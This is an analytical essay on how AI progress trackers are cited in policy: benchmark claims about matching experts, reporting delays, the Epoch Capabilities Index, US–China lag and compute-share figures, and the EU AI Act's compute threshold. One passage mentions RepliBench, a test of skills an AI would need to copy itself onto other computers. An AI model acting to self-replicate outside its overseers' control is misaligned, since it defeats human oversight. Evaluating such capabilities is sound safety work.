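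In the introduction to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute writes that AI can now rival or even outdo "human experts in an increasing number of domains". This is the report's most quotable claim, but it doesn't mention the tests behind it. The institute based it on its own tests of more than 30 systems, not on either tracker's chart. Elsewhere the institute says more precisely that models are surpassing "expert baselines".

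A baseline is a score on a set of tasks, but work in a domain such as cybersecurity also includes deciding which tasks need doing. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years of experience. This is fast progress, but a model can complete some expert-level tasks without being able to do everything an expert does. The institute makes a similar distinction for RepliBench, its test of the skills an AI would need to copy itself onto other computers, noting that a model with a perfect score wouldn't necessarily be able to copy itself in reality.

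### The delay between data and publication

Even a carefully worded chart can mislead if AI improves before the report comes out. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 covered evidence published before 5 December 2024. The newest score in its GPQA Diamond chart was o1-preview's 70%, which the caption described as matching experts. Later that December, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 87.7%, so the chart was almost 18 points out of date when the report was published. The report sensibly included an update from its chair on advances made after the writing was finished.

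The older part of that edition's human-performance chart was even more out of date. It used Kiela's data from 2021 for six tests, including ImageNet and SQuAD. In 2023, Kiela and colleagues had called their original chart "hopelessly outdated". The old results were still correct, and the edition added newer tests, but several of the lines showed comparisons that had been settled years before. Our World in Data's version has no results after 2023 and isn't due for an update until January 2027.

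Trackers sometimes change how they test models as well as adding new models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that on 12 February 2026 Epoch made a major upgrade to the software through which models work on the tasks and increased the amount of text they may use. The models that Epoch retested scored significantly higher, although they had not changed. Epoch's default graph now shows only results from the new version. The safety report came out that same month with the old results, so an official who compared its chart with Epoch's website would mistake part of the upgrade's effect for progress in AI.

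Delay caused the most trouble for the 2026 edition's list of things AI cannot do. Bengio and colleagues, who used evidence published before December 2025, wrote that most experts agreed AI could not solve mathematics and science problems that "require novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning". This was debatable even then, because AI systems had already discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs, as they mention a page later.

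Bengio and colleagues also report that AI systems, guided by people, had designed new proteins for medical use, which researchers then validated in a laboratory. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By autumn 2026, the item on the list was out of date, because AI had proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades.

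A higher score on FrontierMath would not have settled the matter in the same way, because mathematicians wrote its problems together with their solutions. Even a perfect score would show only that AI could find what people already knew. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes a successor, FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of problems that people have tried and failed to solve but whose solutions a computer can check. Since people have solved none of these problems, a chart of scores on that test could only place the line for human performance at zero.

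Delay usually makes AI look weaker than it is, while loose wording about experts makes it look stronger. These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different claims. In 2026 an official could have believed that AI had surpassed experts in software engineering but couldn't do original mathematics, and the evidence for the second belief would have been worse. Bengio and colleagues call reviews like theirs "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field", a warning relevant to anyone who cites the list without its date.

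### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Tests also become less useful as models improve. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group of researchers who study AI testing, calls a test saturated when scores are near the highest achievable level and the best models are no longer statistically distinguishable. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language model tests and found that nearly half were saturated and that older tests were more likely to be. Tests compiled by experts lasted longer, but keeping the questions secret made no clear difference.

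Epoch's answer is its composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, from the joint paper with Google DeepMind researchers, treats a score as the result of a contest between a model's capability and a test's difficulty:

**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))**

The slope measures how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. If the slope is 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, a model one unit better 73%, three units better 95%, and four units better 98%. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models can be compared without having taken the same test, as long as other models link their tests together. When a test saturates, Epoch can add a harder one and continue the same scale.

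This solves the problem that no single test can track AI progress from GPT-3 to the models of 2026. It also corrects the impression that progress has stopped when scores flatten near 100%. In the example above, going from 95% to 98% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 73%. However, this means that small differences near the top may represent large differences in capability, even though a few faulty questions can decide the result there. Harder tests reduce this problem but need frequent replacement.

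The index assumes that a model has one general ability. A model that scores 90% in mathematics and 50% in programming could get the same number as one that scores 70% in both, although the difference would matter a great deal to a government worried about cyberattacks. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to fix this by measuring four abilities, but its data cover only 6% of the possible pairs of test-takers and tests, with about six scores for the average test-taker. Many combinations of abilities explain those scores equally well, so the paper adds further assumptions to get a single answer. Much of a composite score may therefore come from the statistical model filling gaps in the data.

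The number also has no everyday meaning. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* uses the example of a capability score of 2.54 on the joint paper's scale, and adds human results to give readers a reference point. The comparison again depends on who the humans were. In the data for the four-axis version, people without special skills had mostly taken tests that are easy for humans, which makes it hard to compare them with experts. The model therefore has to assume the ranking of human groups.

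The chart that Mahmood submitted with his testimony to Congress showed the index without any human reference point. Committee members could see from it which country was ahead, but not what either country's best model could do.

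## Figures on the US lead over China in testimony and White House reports

American officials and witnesses describe the US lead over China mainly by citing how many months Chinese models are behind and how much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. The best-known figures, seven months and 74%, both come from Epoch AI. They often come up in arguments over export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022.

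### How Epoch measures the lag

On 2 January 2026, Epoch AI reported that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best Chinese score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and looked for the last day on which the best American model had been no better:

**lag = today − last day when the best US score was no more than 1 point above China's current best**

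The lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, which shortens it. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, and was four months at its shortest.

The gap at the time of publication differed from the average. By Epoch's own method, the lag on 2 January 2026 was about eight and a half months, because no Chinese model had yet caught up with OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025.

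The lag on any single day is also sensitive to small differences in score. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had the highest score of any Chinese model, 145.3, against 146.8 for o3. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point more, Epoch would have counted it as o3's equal. The lag would then have run from July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, and come to slightly less than six months. Half a point is well within the margin of error, since the confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2. An average over three years is more reliable because some of these errors cancel out.

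A lag in months also doesn't show how much worse the Chinese models are. In January 2026, the best of them was about 9 points behind the best American model. That May, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and most of which come from China, had averaged 8 points and only four months behind closed models since the start of the year. The gap in points was almost the same, but the lag was half as long, presumably because the frontier was moving faster. (The two comparisons don't cover exactly the same models.)

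### What witnesses told Congress

At the House hearing of 16 April 2026, Mahmood gave the seven-month average as the current gap and took the steady lag in his chart as a sign of distillation.

A lag that has ranged from four to 14 months isn't especially consistent. And even a perfectly steady lag wouldn't need copying to explain it. Suppose a Chinese company always has a tenth of its American rival's compute, and both make equally good use of it. Then:

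**lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(annual growth factor)**

If compute grows 5x a year and training methods become three times more efficient each year, effective compute grows 15x a year, and a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute stays about 10 months behind. A tenfold gap is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined.

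Mahmood cited better evidence of distillation than the chart. Anthropic had reported that Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. This supports the claim that distillation happens on a large scale, but doesn't show how many months distillation saves. Mahmood conceded that its effect on Chinese progress is hard to estimate.

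At the same hearing, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, put China's lag at "several months or more" (Chan 2026). He used a chart from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis instead of Epoch's. His estimate is vaguer than Mahmood's but fits the evidence better, because he doesn't present an average as a current measurement.

Chan agreed that distillation was serious but said it didn't fully explain Chinese progress. Distillation can improve a model only so far, and American researchers recognise innovations in Chinese companies' published work. Chan thought the main constraint on Chinese companies was a shortage of computing power, caused by export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025.

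The third witness, David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, another think tank, gave no estimate of the lag. Feith (2026) argued in *AI and the American Dream*, a statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June, that compute would probably decide the competition. He said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best, and cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

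Feith used smuggling data from Epoch AI, which he named only in the endnotes. He told senators that "independent analysis" put the amount of computing power smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses different chips in terms of Nvidia's H100. The middle estimate was 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. These figures match Epoch's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Feith left out that direct evidence, from indictments and press investigations, covers nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and that the rest of the middle estimate allows for undetected smuggling.

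### Why other estimates of the lag differ

Other analysts have estimated the lag at two to ten months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives one of the shortest estimates. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
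|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Best Chinese and best US models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, earlier open-weight study | Best open-weight model and best model overall, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, as reported by NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models | 4–7 months |
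| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best proprietary models, on one day | 3 months |

The two figures differ partly because they cover different periods. Epoch AI's seven months is an average that includes 2023 and early 2024, when Chinese companies were furthest behind, while Raschka's three months is the lag on a single day. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 over the next 29 days because no better open-weight model came out. The initial lag was 52 days if counted from 23 October, when Moonshot offered the model through its paid service (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

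The estimates also differ in whether they compare countries or compare open models with closed ones. The two comparisons are now nearly the same because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, but they used to differ more. Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model from 2024, was 71 days behind at its release by Raschka's measure. A model like that shortens the open-weight lag but not the Chinese lag, which probably explains much of the difference between Epoch's estimates of three months for open models and seven months for Chinese models.

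The measured lead also depends on the test. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time and where the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1. On the company's main index, Kimi scored 55 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53, according to Willison. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi, with 58.

The gap between public and private benchmarks is more worrying for judging what the models can do, because contamination mainly affects public tests. If it affects open-weight models more than closed ones, the lags measured on public tests are too short. But the comparison in *How far behind are open models?* uses only 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points, so the difference could partly reflect which tests happened to be private.

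China's lag has probably shrunk, but by less than the difference between Epoch's estimate of seven months and Raschka's of three suggests. The AI Security Institute provides the best evidence because it compares its own estimates over time. It put the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025 and at four to seven months after that. An official who quoted Epoch's figure at the end of 2026 would overstate the lag for most purposes, and one who quoted Raschka's would be relying on one model. All these estimates cover only released models, and American companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

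### How 74% of a sample became 74% of the world

The other figure comes from Epoch's dataset of AI supercomputers, or GPU clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that developers can use together. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues described the data in "Trends in AI Supercomputers", which Epoch published in April 2025. That June, Epoch published a shorter analysis titled "The US hosts the majority of GPU cluster performance, followed by China".

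*The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff note, describes the United States as "controlling an estimated 74 percent of global high-end AI compute", with 14% for China and 4.8% for the EU. According to the note under the chart, the data cover an estimated 10–20% of the world total. The 74% is therefore the US share of the clusters Epoch had found, but the text presents it as the share of all clusters worldwide.

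The word "controlling" is a second change, because Epoch recorded where clusters were, and a company from one country can rent chips in another. Feith told senators that Chinese companies rent chips in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and even Virginia.

In January 2026 the figure appeared in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a report by the Council of Economic Advisers, the White House agency that advises the president on economics. The report says the United States had "about 74 percent of the world's compute capacity for AI" as of May 2025. It leaves out the words "estimated" and "high-end", which makes the claim broader than Haag's. The caveat that the dataset represents about 10–20% of global GPU cluster performance appears only in the note under the chart.

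The Council cites Epoch directly for the 74% and Haag's note for other figures, so its economists could have taken the number from either source. Anyone who reads only the text of either document will miss the most important fact about the data.

Haag was more careful in an appendix on China, calling measures of the country's high-end compute "unreliable" because China largely hides both its chip-building and its evasion of export controls. The Federal Reserve (2026) went further in a later note based on Epoch's data, telling readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. It also left China out of its chart of planned clusters.

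### What a 10–20% sample can establish

If nothing is known about the clusters that Epoch missed, the sample says very little. The true American share is:

**US share = coverage × 74% + (1 − coverage) × US share of the missing clusters**

With 10% coverage, the US share could be anywhere from 7% (if none of the missing clusters were American) to 97% (if all of them were). With 20% coverage, it could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Epoch's sample isn't random. It contains the clusters that left enough public evidence for someone to find them, so it is less reliable than a poll of a randomly chosen fifth of a country's voters, which would give the result almost exactly.

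The extremes are implausible, so it is more useful to ask how much harder Chinese clusters would have to be to find than clusters elsewhere before the ranking changed. The table assumes that Epoch was as likely to find a cluster in the United States as in any other country except China.

| Chance of finding a Chinese cluster, relative to others | US share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 74% | 14% |
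| Half | 65% | 25% |
| A third | 58% | 33% |
| A fifth | 47% | 45% |

China would be ahead of the United States only if Epoch were less than about a fifth as likely to find a Chinese cluster as one elsewhere. That isn't impossible, because China has reason to hide its chips, so the sample alone can't prove that the United States leads.

Other evidence makes it very unlikely. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated national shares by a quite different method, using customs records and data on domestic chip production. It found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Customs records might not capture smuggled chips properly. But even if the 10% left out all of them, and they made up a third of China's compute, the true share would be only about 15%.

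Ownership data also suggest a US lead. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This estimate doesn't show where the chips are or who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they train on. When it introduced this data, Epoch AI judged that smuggling was unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to close much of the gap.

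An estimate from outside Epoch allows a rough check. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports about 2.7 million H100-equivalents from adding up China's supply, including Western cloud services that Chinese companies rent, and 2.8 million from estimating its demand. The world total passed 15 million in Epoch's January 2026 count, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That would make China's share about 18%. The demand estimate involved a good deal of guesswork, as its author admits, so its agreement with the supply figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

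Chinese factories can't be making up the difference either. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The 74% figure was therefore probably about right, although neither Haag nor the Council could have known that from the sample. Most of the confirming evidence came later, much of it also from Epoch. A careful official in January 2026 could have written that the United States had roughly three-quarters of the computing power in known AI clusters, and very likely more computing power overall than any other country.

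### The other charts in the Council's paper

The Council of Economic Advisers credits Epoch or the AI Index for nine of the 14 charts in its paper, and uses them to argue that AI is advancing very quickly and that America leads.

| Chart | Sources credited |
|---|---|
| Training compute of AI models | Epoch AI |
| Cloud-rental cost of training | Epoch AI |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Epoch AI and press reports |
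| OpenAI's past revenue compared with other fast-growing companies | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's projected revenue, compared in the same way | Epoch AI |
| Private AI investment by country in 2024 | AI Index and Quid |
| Large AI systems by country | Epoch AI and Our World in Data |
| GPU clusters by country | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models by the origin of their hardware | Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress |

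In their note to the cost chart, the economists clearly explain some of its limitations. The figures are estimates based on rental prices and cover only the final training run.

The chart of large AI systems counts models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. In 2024, 154 of the 331 worldwide were American. The text calls these systems "of size about equal to GPT-3", but 10^23 FLOP is the minimum, and the largest models on the list used thousands of times more than that.

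The paper also gives two figures for American private investment in AI in 2024, $94 billion in one place and $109 billion in another, both from the data company Quid. The chart with the lower figure also cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the consumer price index, so that figure is probably adjusted for inflation. American prices rose by about 16% between 2021 and 2024, and converting $109 billion to 2021 dollars gives almost exactly $94 billion. The Council doesn't explain the difference, so a reader could easily think one figure is a mistake.

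The investment chart makes the US lead over China look very large, at $109 billion to $9 billion, because it leaves out public money. The Council acknowledges this omission and puts Chinese public spending on AI at an estimated $56 billion in 2025. The ratio for private money also depends on the source. Haag gives OECD figures for venture capital in AI start-ups from 2012 to 2024 that total $598 billion for the United States and $276 billion for China, a ratio of about two to one, compared with twelve to one in the chart.

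The Council's economists wrote that the gap in quality between countries' best models was "relatively small". They cited a Microsoft report that put Israel, the last of seven countries with a model in the top 200, 11 months behind the United States. They didn't use Epoch's seven-month figure and gave no separate figure for China.

The last part of the paper lists the Trump administration's policies under the same headings as the charts: investment, performance and adoption. They include:

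- a July 2025 tax law that lets companies write off data-centre equipment immediately
- trade deals, including a European commitment to buy $40 billion of American AI chips
- the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommends faster environmental approval for data centres and direct federal investment in AI
- executive orders to speed up permits and reduce state-level barriers
- measures to increase energy production

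The charts in the paper can't have shaped these policies, because the administration had already adopted the main ones when the paper came out. The economists' estimates of the policies' effect on growth, such as an extra 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year from deregulation, come from the Council's earlier work on the whole economy, not from the tracker data. The list of policies would surely have been the same if the American share of the world's AI compute had been 60%. The government could even have concluded from the actual share, three-quarters, that the industry didn't need a tax break.

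### One set of figures, opposite views of export controls

Feith and Chan largely agree on the facts about compute but draw different conclusions. Both say that the United States has far more of it than China, that Chinese companies are short of it and that export controls are one reason.

Feith wants tighter controls because he thinks the American advantage will last only if policy protects it. He supports bills against smuggling, remote access to restricted chips and sales of chipmaking equipment. Chan would keep the existing controls but focus mostly on other policies. He thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but have also pushed China to build its own chip industry, and may speed up that industry's development in the long run.

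Chan and Feith each cite a statistic on Chinese chips that supports his argument. Chan cites an estimate that domestic companies had 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. Feith cites the figure of 1–2% for Chinese production as a share of American production. Both can be right, because Chinese companies can win a large share of a market that American companies are barred from serving while producing very little by world standards. In reply to the point about self-sufficiency, Feith argues that loosening the rules wouldn't stop China from pursuing it, because China also came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls.

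Feith treats the estimate that a third of China's compute is smuggled as a reason to enforce the controls better, but an opponent of the controls could also cite it as proof that they don't work. Chan takes a position between these, listing smuggling as one of several likely reasons Chinese companies have stayed close behind.

Feith and the Council of Economic Advisers both drew on the Institute for Progress report on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Feith used its production estimate to argue for keeping advanced chips out of China. The Council cited its finding that almost all Chinese models are trained on American hardware as a sign of American strength. The Council's paper appeared the month after the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, a decision Feith criticised. The paper's list of policies doesn't mention export controls.

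These disagreements are about what would have happened without the controls, which neither the seven-month figure nor the 74% figure can show. Supporters can say that China is behind because of the controls, and opponents can say that it is only a few months behind despite them. A comparison with the period before October 2022 would help, but Epoch's capability data start in January 2023. The Council of Economic Advisers' chart of GPU clusters goes back to 2019, and the note beneath it lists the dates of the controls, which encourages readers to look for their effect. But the controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to hide their chips, so secrecy could explain some of any fall in China's share of known clusters after 2022.

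## How the EU came to a threshold of 10^25 operations

In the American documents, Epoch's figures on China mostly supported policies that officials and witnesses already favoured. EU law uses compute more directly. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP has extra legal duties unless it persuades the European Commission to make an exception. Legislators agreed on that number in December 2023. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, was trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over twice the threshold. There is little evidence that this estimate influenced the threshold, although the closeness of the two numbers suggests it might have.

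### What Article 51 does

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a "model with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also counts if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria listed in an annex, such as the number of users.

The Act leaves it to the Commission to specify how to measure high-impact capabilities, but presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply even if the developer releases the model as open source.

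The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the notification procedure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total number of operations before the main run starts. If the estimate is below 10^25, they must keep checking the estimate as long as they are developing the model.

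A developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. The developer bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission counts safeguards as ways of managing a systemic risk that still exists. The developer's duties apply while the Commission considers its arguments.

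This right to object matters more over time, because the threshold is a fixed number but the European Commission doesn't treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level, since the most advanced models keep improving. The Commission will also consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by early 2026, according to the International AI Safety Report. A new model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have used at most about an eighth as much compute as those runs, and its developer could reasonably claim that it was not among the most advanced. But each developer has to make that case individually and comply in the meantime.

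The Commission can also change the number through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it adopts under powers the legislators gave it. Its documents differ on whether this is a choice or a duty. In the guidelines, the Commission is "empowered" to adjust the threshold, and in its 2025 questions and answers it wrote that it "may" do so. In later answers about the guidelines, it wrote that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary". Someone still has to decide when a change is necessary, so the stronger wording may make little difference in practice.

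### The negotiations of autumn 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by the risks of its uses. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later added rules on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In a paper on the points still open, the Council described its approach as regulating general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses. Parliament instead wanted duties for "foundation models", then the usual term for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Its June 2023 version of the Act applied these duties whatever the model's risk category, as Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) explains.

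The idea of a separate group for the most powerful models came up at the talks on 2 and 3 October. The Commission verbally proposed a "two-tier compromise", according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). Developers would follow basic good practice, such as documentation and testing, and the negotiators would consider heavier duties, such as outside audits, for an upper tier. Gulf News reported a preliminary plan to put extra constraints on the biggest systems. The newspaper gave GPT-4 as an example of the models that worried the negotiators, and said the negotiators didn't want to overburden start-ups.

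Any such plan needed a rule for deciding which models were in the upper tier. Compute was already a candidate in October, when Google (2023) called thresholds based on FLOP, training data or user numbers "unsuitable" in a paper on the tiered approach. Google wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications, with a code of practice for the most advanced models.

Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, led the talks for the governments. On 17 October it circulated a paper of possible compromises, including some on foundation models, according to the news site Euractiv. In the second week of November, Parliament's lead negotiators suggested a first set of criteria for identifying the most powerful models, Euractiv also reported.

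Then the talks nearly collapsed. France and Germany opposed the stricter tier for "high-impact" models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. They argued that the rules would hurt European companies such as the French start-up Mistral. Parliament's representatives ended one meeting early. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said that when he left the room he would have put the chance of a deal at "maybe 0% or 10%".

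France, Germany and Italy instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", and the Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update* (2023). The compromise used the term "general-purpose AI models", which remained in the final law. The disagreement was still unresolved on 1 December, when Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre that studies foundation models, described Parliament as insisting on requirements, the Commission as proposing two tiers and the Council as divided.

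The number became public in the last days of the talks. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), dated 7 December, relays a Euractiv report on a compromise document. Under that document, models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would automatically count as "systemic", and an annex would list other criteria for adding models below that threshold. The negotiators reached a political agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December.

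It isn't clear who proposed 10^25 or whether the EU negotiators considered other numbers first. President Biden's executive order had set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations for its reporting rule a few weeks earlier, so the negotiators had a recent example, though they chose a number ten times lower.

### Whether Epoch's estimate was on the table

Before the deal, anyone in Brussels who wanted a figure for GPT-4 could have found Epoch's estimate on its website. The British government had also printed it in a chart of OpenAI's models in its October 2023 paper for the Bletchley summit.

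But no known drafting record names Epoch, the AI Index or any other tracker as the source of 10^25. The case meets none of the three grades of evidence used earlier: no draft cites the estimate, no calculation starts from it, and no negotiator is on record crediting it. Zenner's interview took place about three weeks before the number surfaced, and was about whether there would be a deal at all.

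Two later documents cite the AI Index and Epoch, but neither citation shows that these sources influenced the threshold. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), an analysis published the month after the deal, cites the 2023 AI Index in a footnote. The same footnote cites a database of AI incidents, so it probably concerns harm rather than compute, and the analysis is a commentary, not a drafting document. The European Commission's 2025 questions and answers cite Epoch right after explaining the threshold, but only for a cost estimate from 2024, which came too late to influence the choice.

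The circumstantial evidence is better. If negotiators wanted a compute threshold that covered GPT-4, they needed some idea of how much compute it had used. OpenAI hadn't published a figure, so they must have relied on an outside estimate, a leak or a private conversation with someone who knew. Epoch's estimate was the easiest of these to find. But several people with access to the same second-hand reports could have reached similar totals independently, and a negotiator could have heard "about 2 × 10^25" without learning where it came from.

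The estimate also couldn't have settled the choice by itself. Suppose that negotiators wanted to include GPT-4 and leave out models that smaller companies could afford to train. Meta's Llama 2-70B, a leading open model of 2023, took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Any threshold between that and the GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 would separate the two models, so both 10^24 and 10^25 would work. The higher threshold left more room for companies like Mistral, which France and Germany were trying to protect. On this account, the GPT-4 estimate set an upper limit, and negotiators chose a threshold closer to it for political reasons.

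This is only a plausible reconstruction, but if negotiators did rely on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 in this way, they needed only its order of magnitude. If Epoch had put GPT-4 at 1.5 × 10^25 or 8 × 10^25, the highest power of ten below it would still have been 10^25. An estimate of 9 × 10^24 would have implied a threshold of 10^24, and one of 1.2 × 10^26 would have implied 10^26.

### How far off the GPT-4 estimate could be

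Training GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have required, for example, 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 days at 35% of their top speed of 312 trillion operations a second:

**25,000 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) × 312 trillion × 35% ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP**

OpenAI hasn't confirmed any of these inputs, and modest changes to all of them can bring the total just below the threshold. With 16,000 chips, 75 days and 30% utilisation, the total is 9.7 × 10^24 operations.

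If the estimate is wrong by up to a factor of three in either direction, the true value is between 7 × 10^24 and 6.3 × 10^25. Epoch allows that much error even for its most reliable estimates, and a factor of 31 for speculative ones such as GPT-4's. The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report allowed a factor of five.

The table shows what each range implies. The right-hand column assumes that the range contains the true value nine times out of ten and that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

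| Error either way | Range for GPT-4 (FLOP) | Chance that GPT-4 was below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^25 | 13% |
| 5 times | 4.2 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^26 | 22% |
| 31 times | 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 | 36% |

The last row may be too pessimistic, because 31 is a general figure for a class of poorly documented models. GPT-4 was probably above the threshold, but even in the most favorable row there is about a one-in-eight chance that legislators set the threshold too high to include the model they most wanted to cover.

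If GPT-4 had fallen below the threshold, the problem would have been manageable, because the Commission could still have designated it under the other route in Article 51. Underestimating GPT-4's compute would have been harder to notice. If GPT-4 took 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold was about a sixth of its compute, and the law would cover models considerably weaker than the ones negotiators had in mind.

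### Why the developer's own figure counts

Duties under the law depend on the developer's own figure. If they depended on public estimates, an uncertainty of this size would make the law unworkable. The developer knows how many chips it has reserved and for how long, and the figure is needed before there is a finished model for outsiders to study.

The European Commission asks for that figure to two significant digits, with an explanation of the method. Developers can use either of Epoch's two main methods, but they must believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions.

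A 30% margin still leaves some doubt near the threshold. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP might have used 1.17 × 10^25. Reported figures below about 7.7 × 10^24 are safely under the threshold, and those above about 1.4 × 10^25 are safely over it. For an Epoch estimate with the best grade, the uncertain range is wider, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25.

The legal total can also differ from a public estimate because it covers more. The Act counts computation intended to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission wants the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. The guidelines draw the line as follows:

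| Counts towards the total | Doesn't have to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Testing the finished model |
| Generating private artificial data, including discarded samples | Generating artificial data that anyone can access |
| Training any existing models whose weights the developer merged into the new one | Training the teacher model used in distillation |
| Other computing that directly updates the model | Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something |

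Imagine a company that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model. To make some of the training text, it had another model with 100 billion active parameters write 10 trillion tokens, and kept the best tenth. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter:

**2 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 2 × 10^24 FLOP**

The legal total is 1.1 × 10^25 operations, above the threshold. An outsider who knew the model's size and the amount of training text, but didn't know about the discarded nine-tenths, would estimate 9 × 10^24 operations and conclude that the company had no duty to notify.

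The exemption for teacher models, by contrast, lets a company train a small model on the answers of a much larger one without counting the operations used to train the larger one, although that training is a large part of why the small model performs well. The Commission would have to designate such a model individually if it thought the model's capabilities were high enough.

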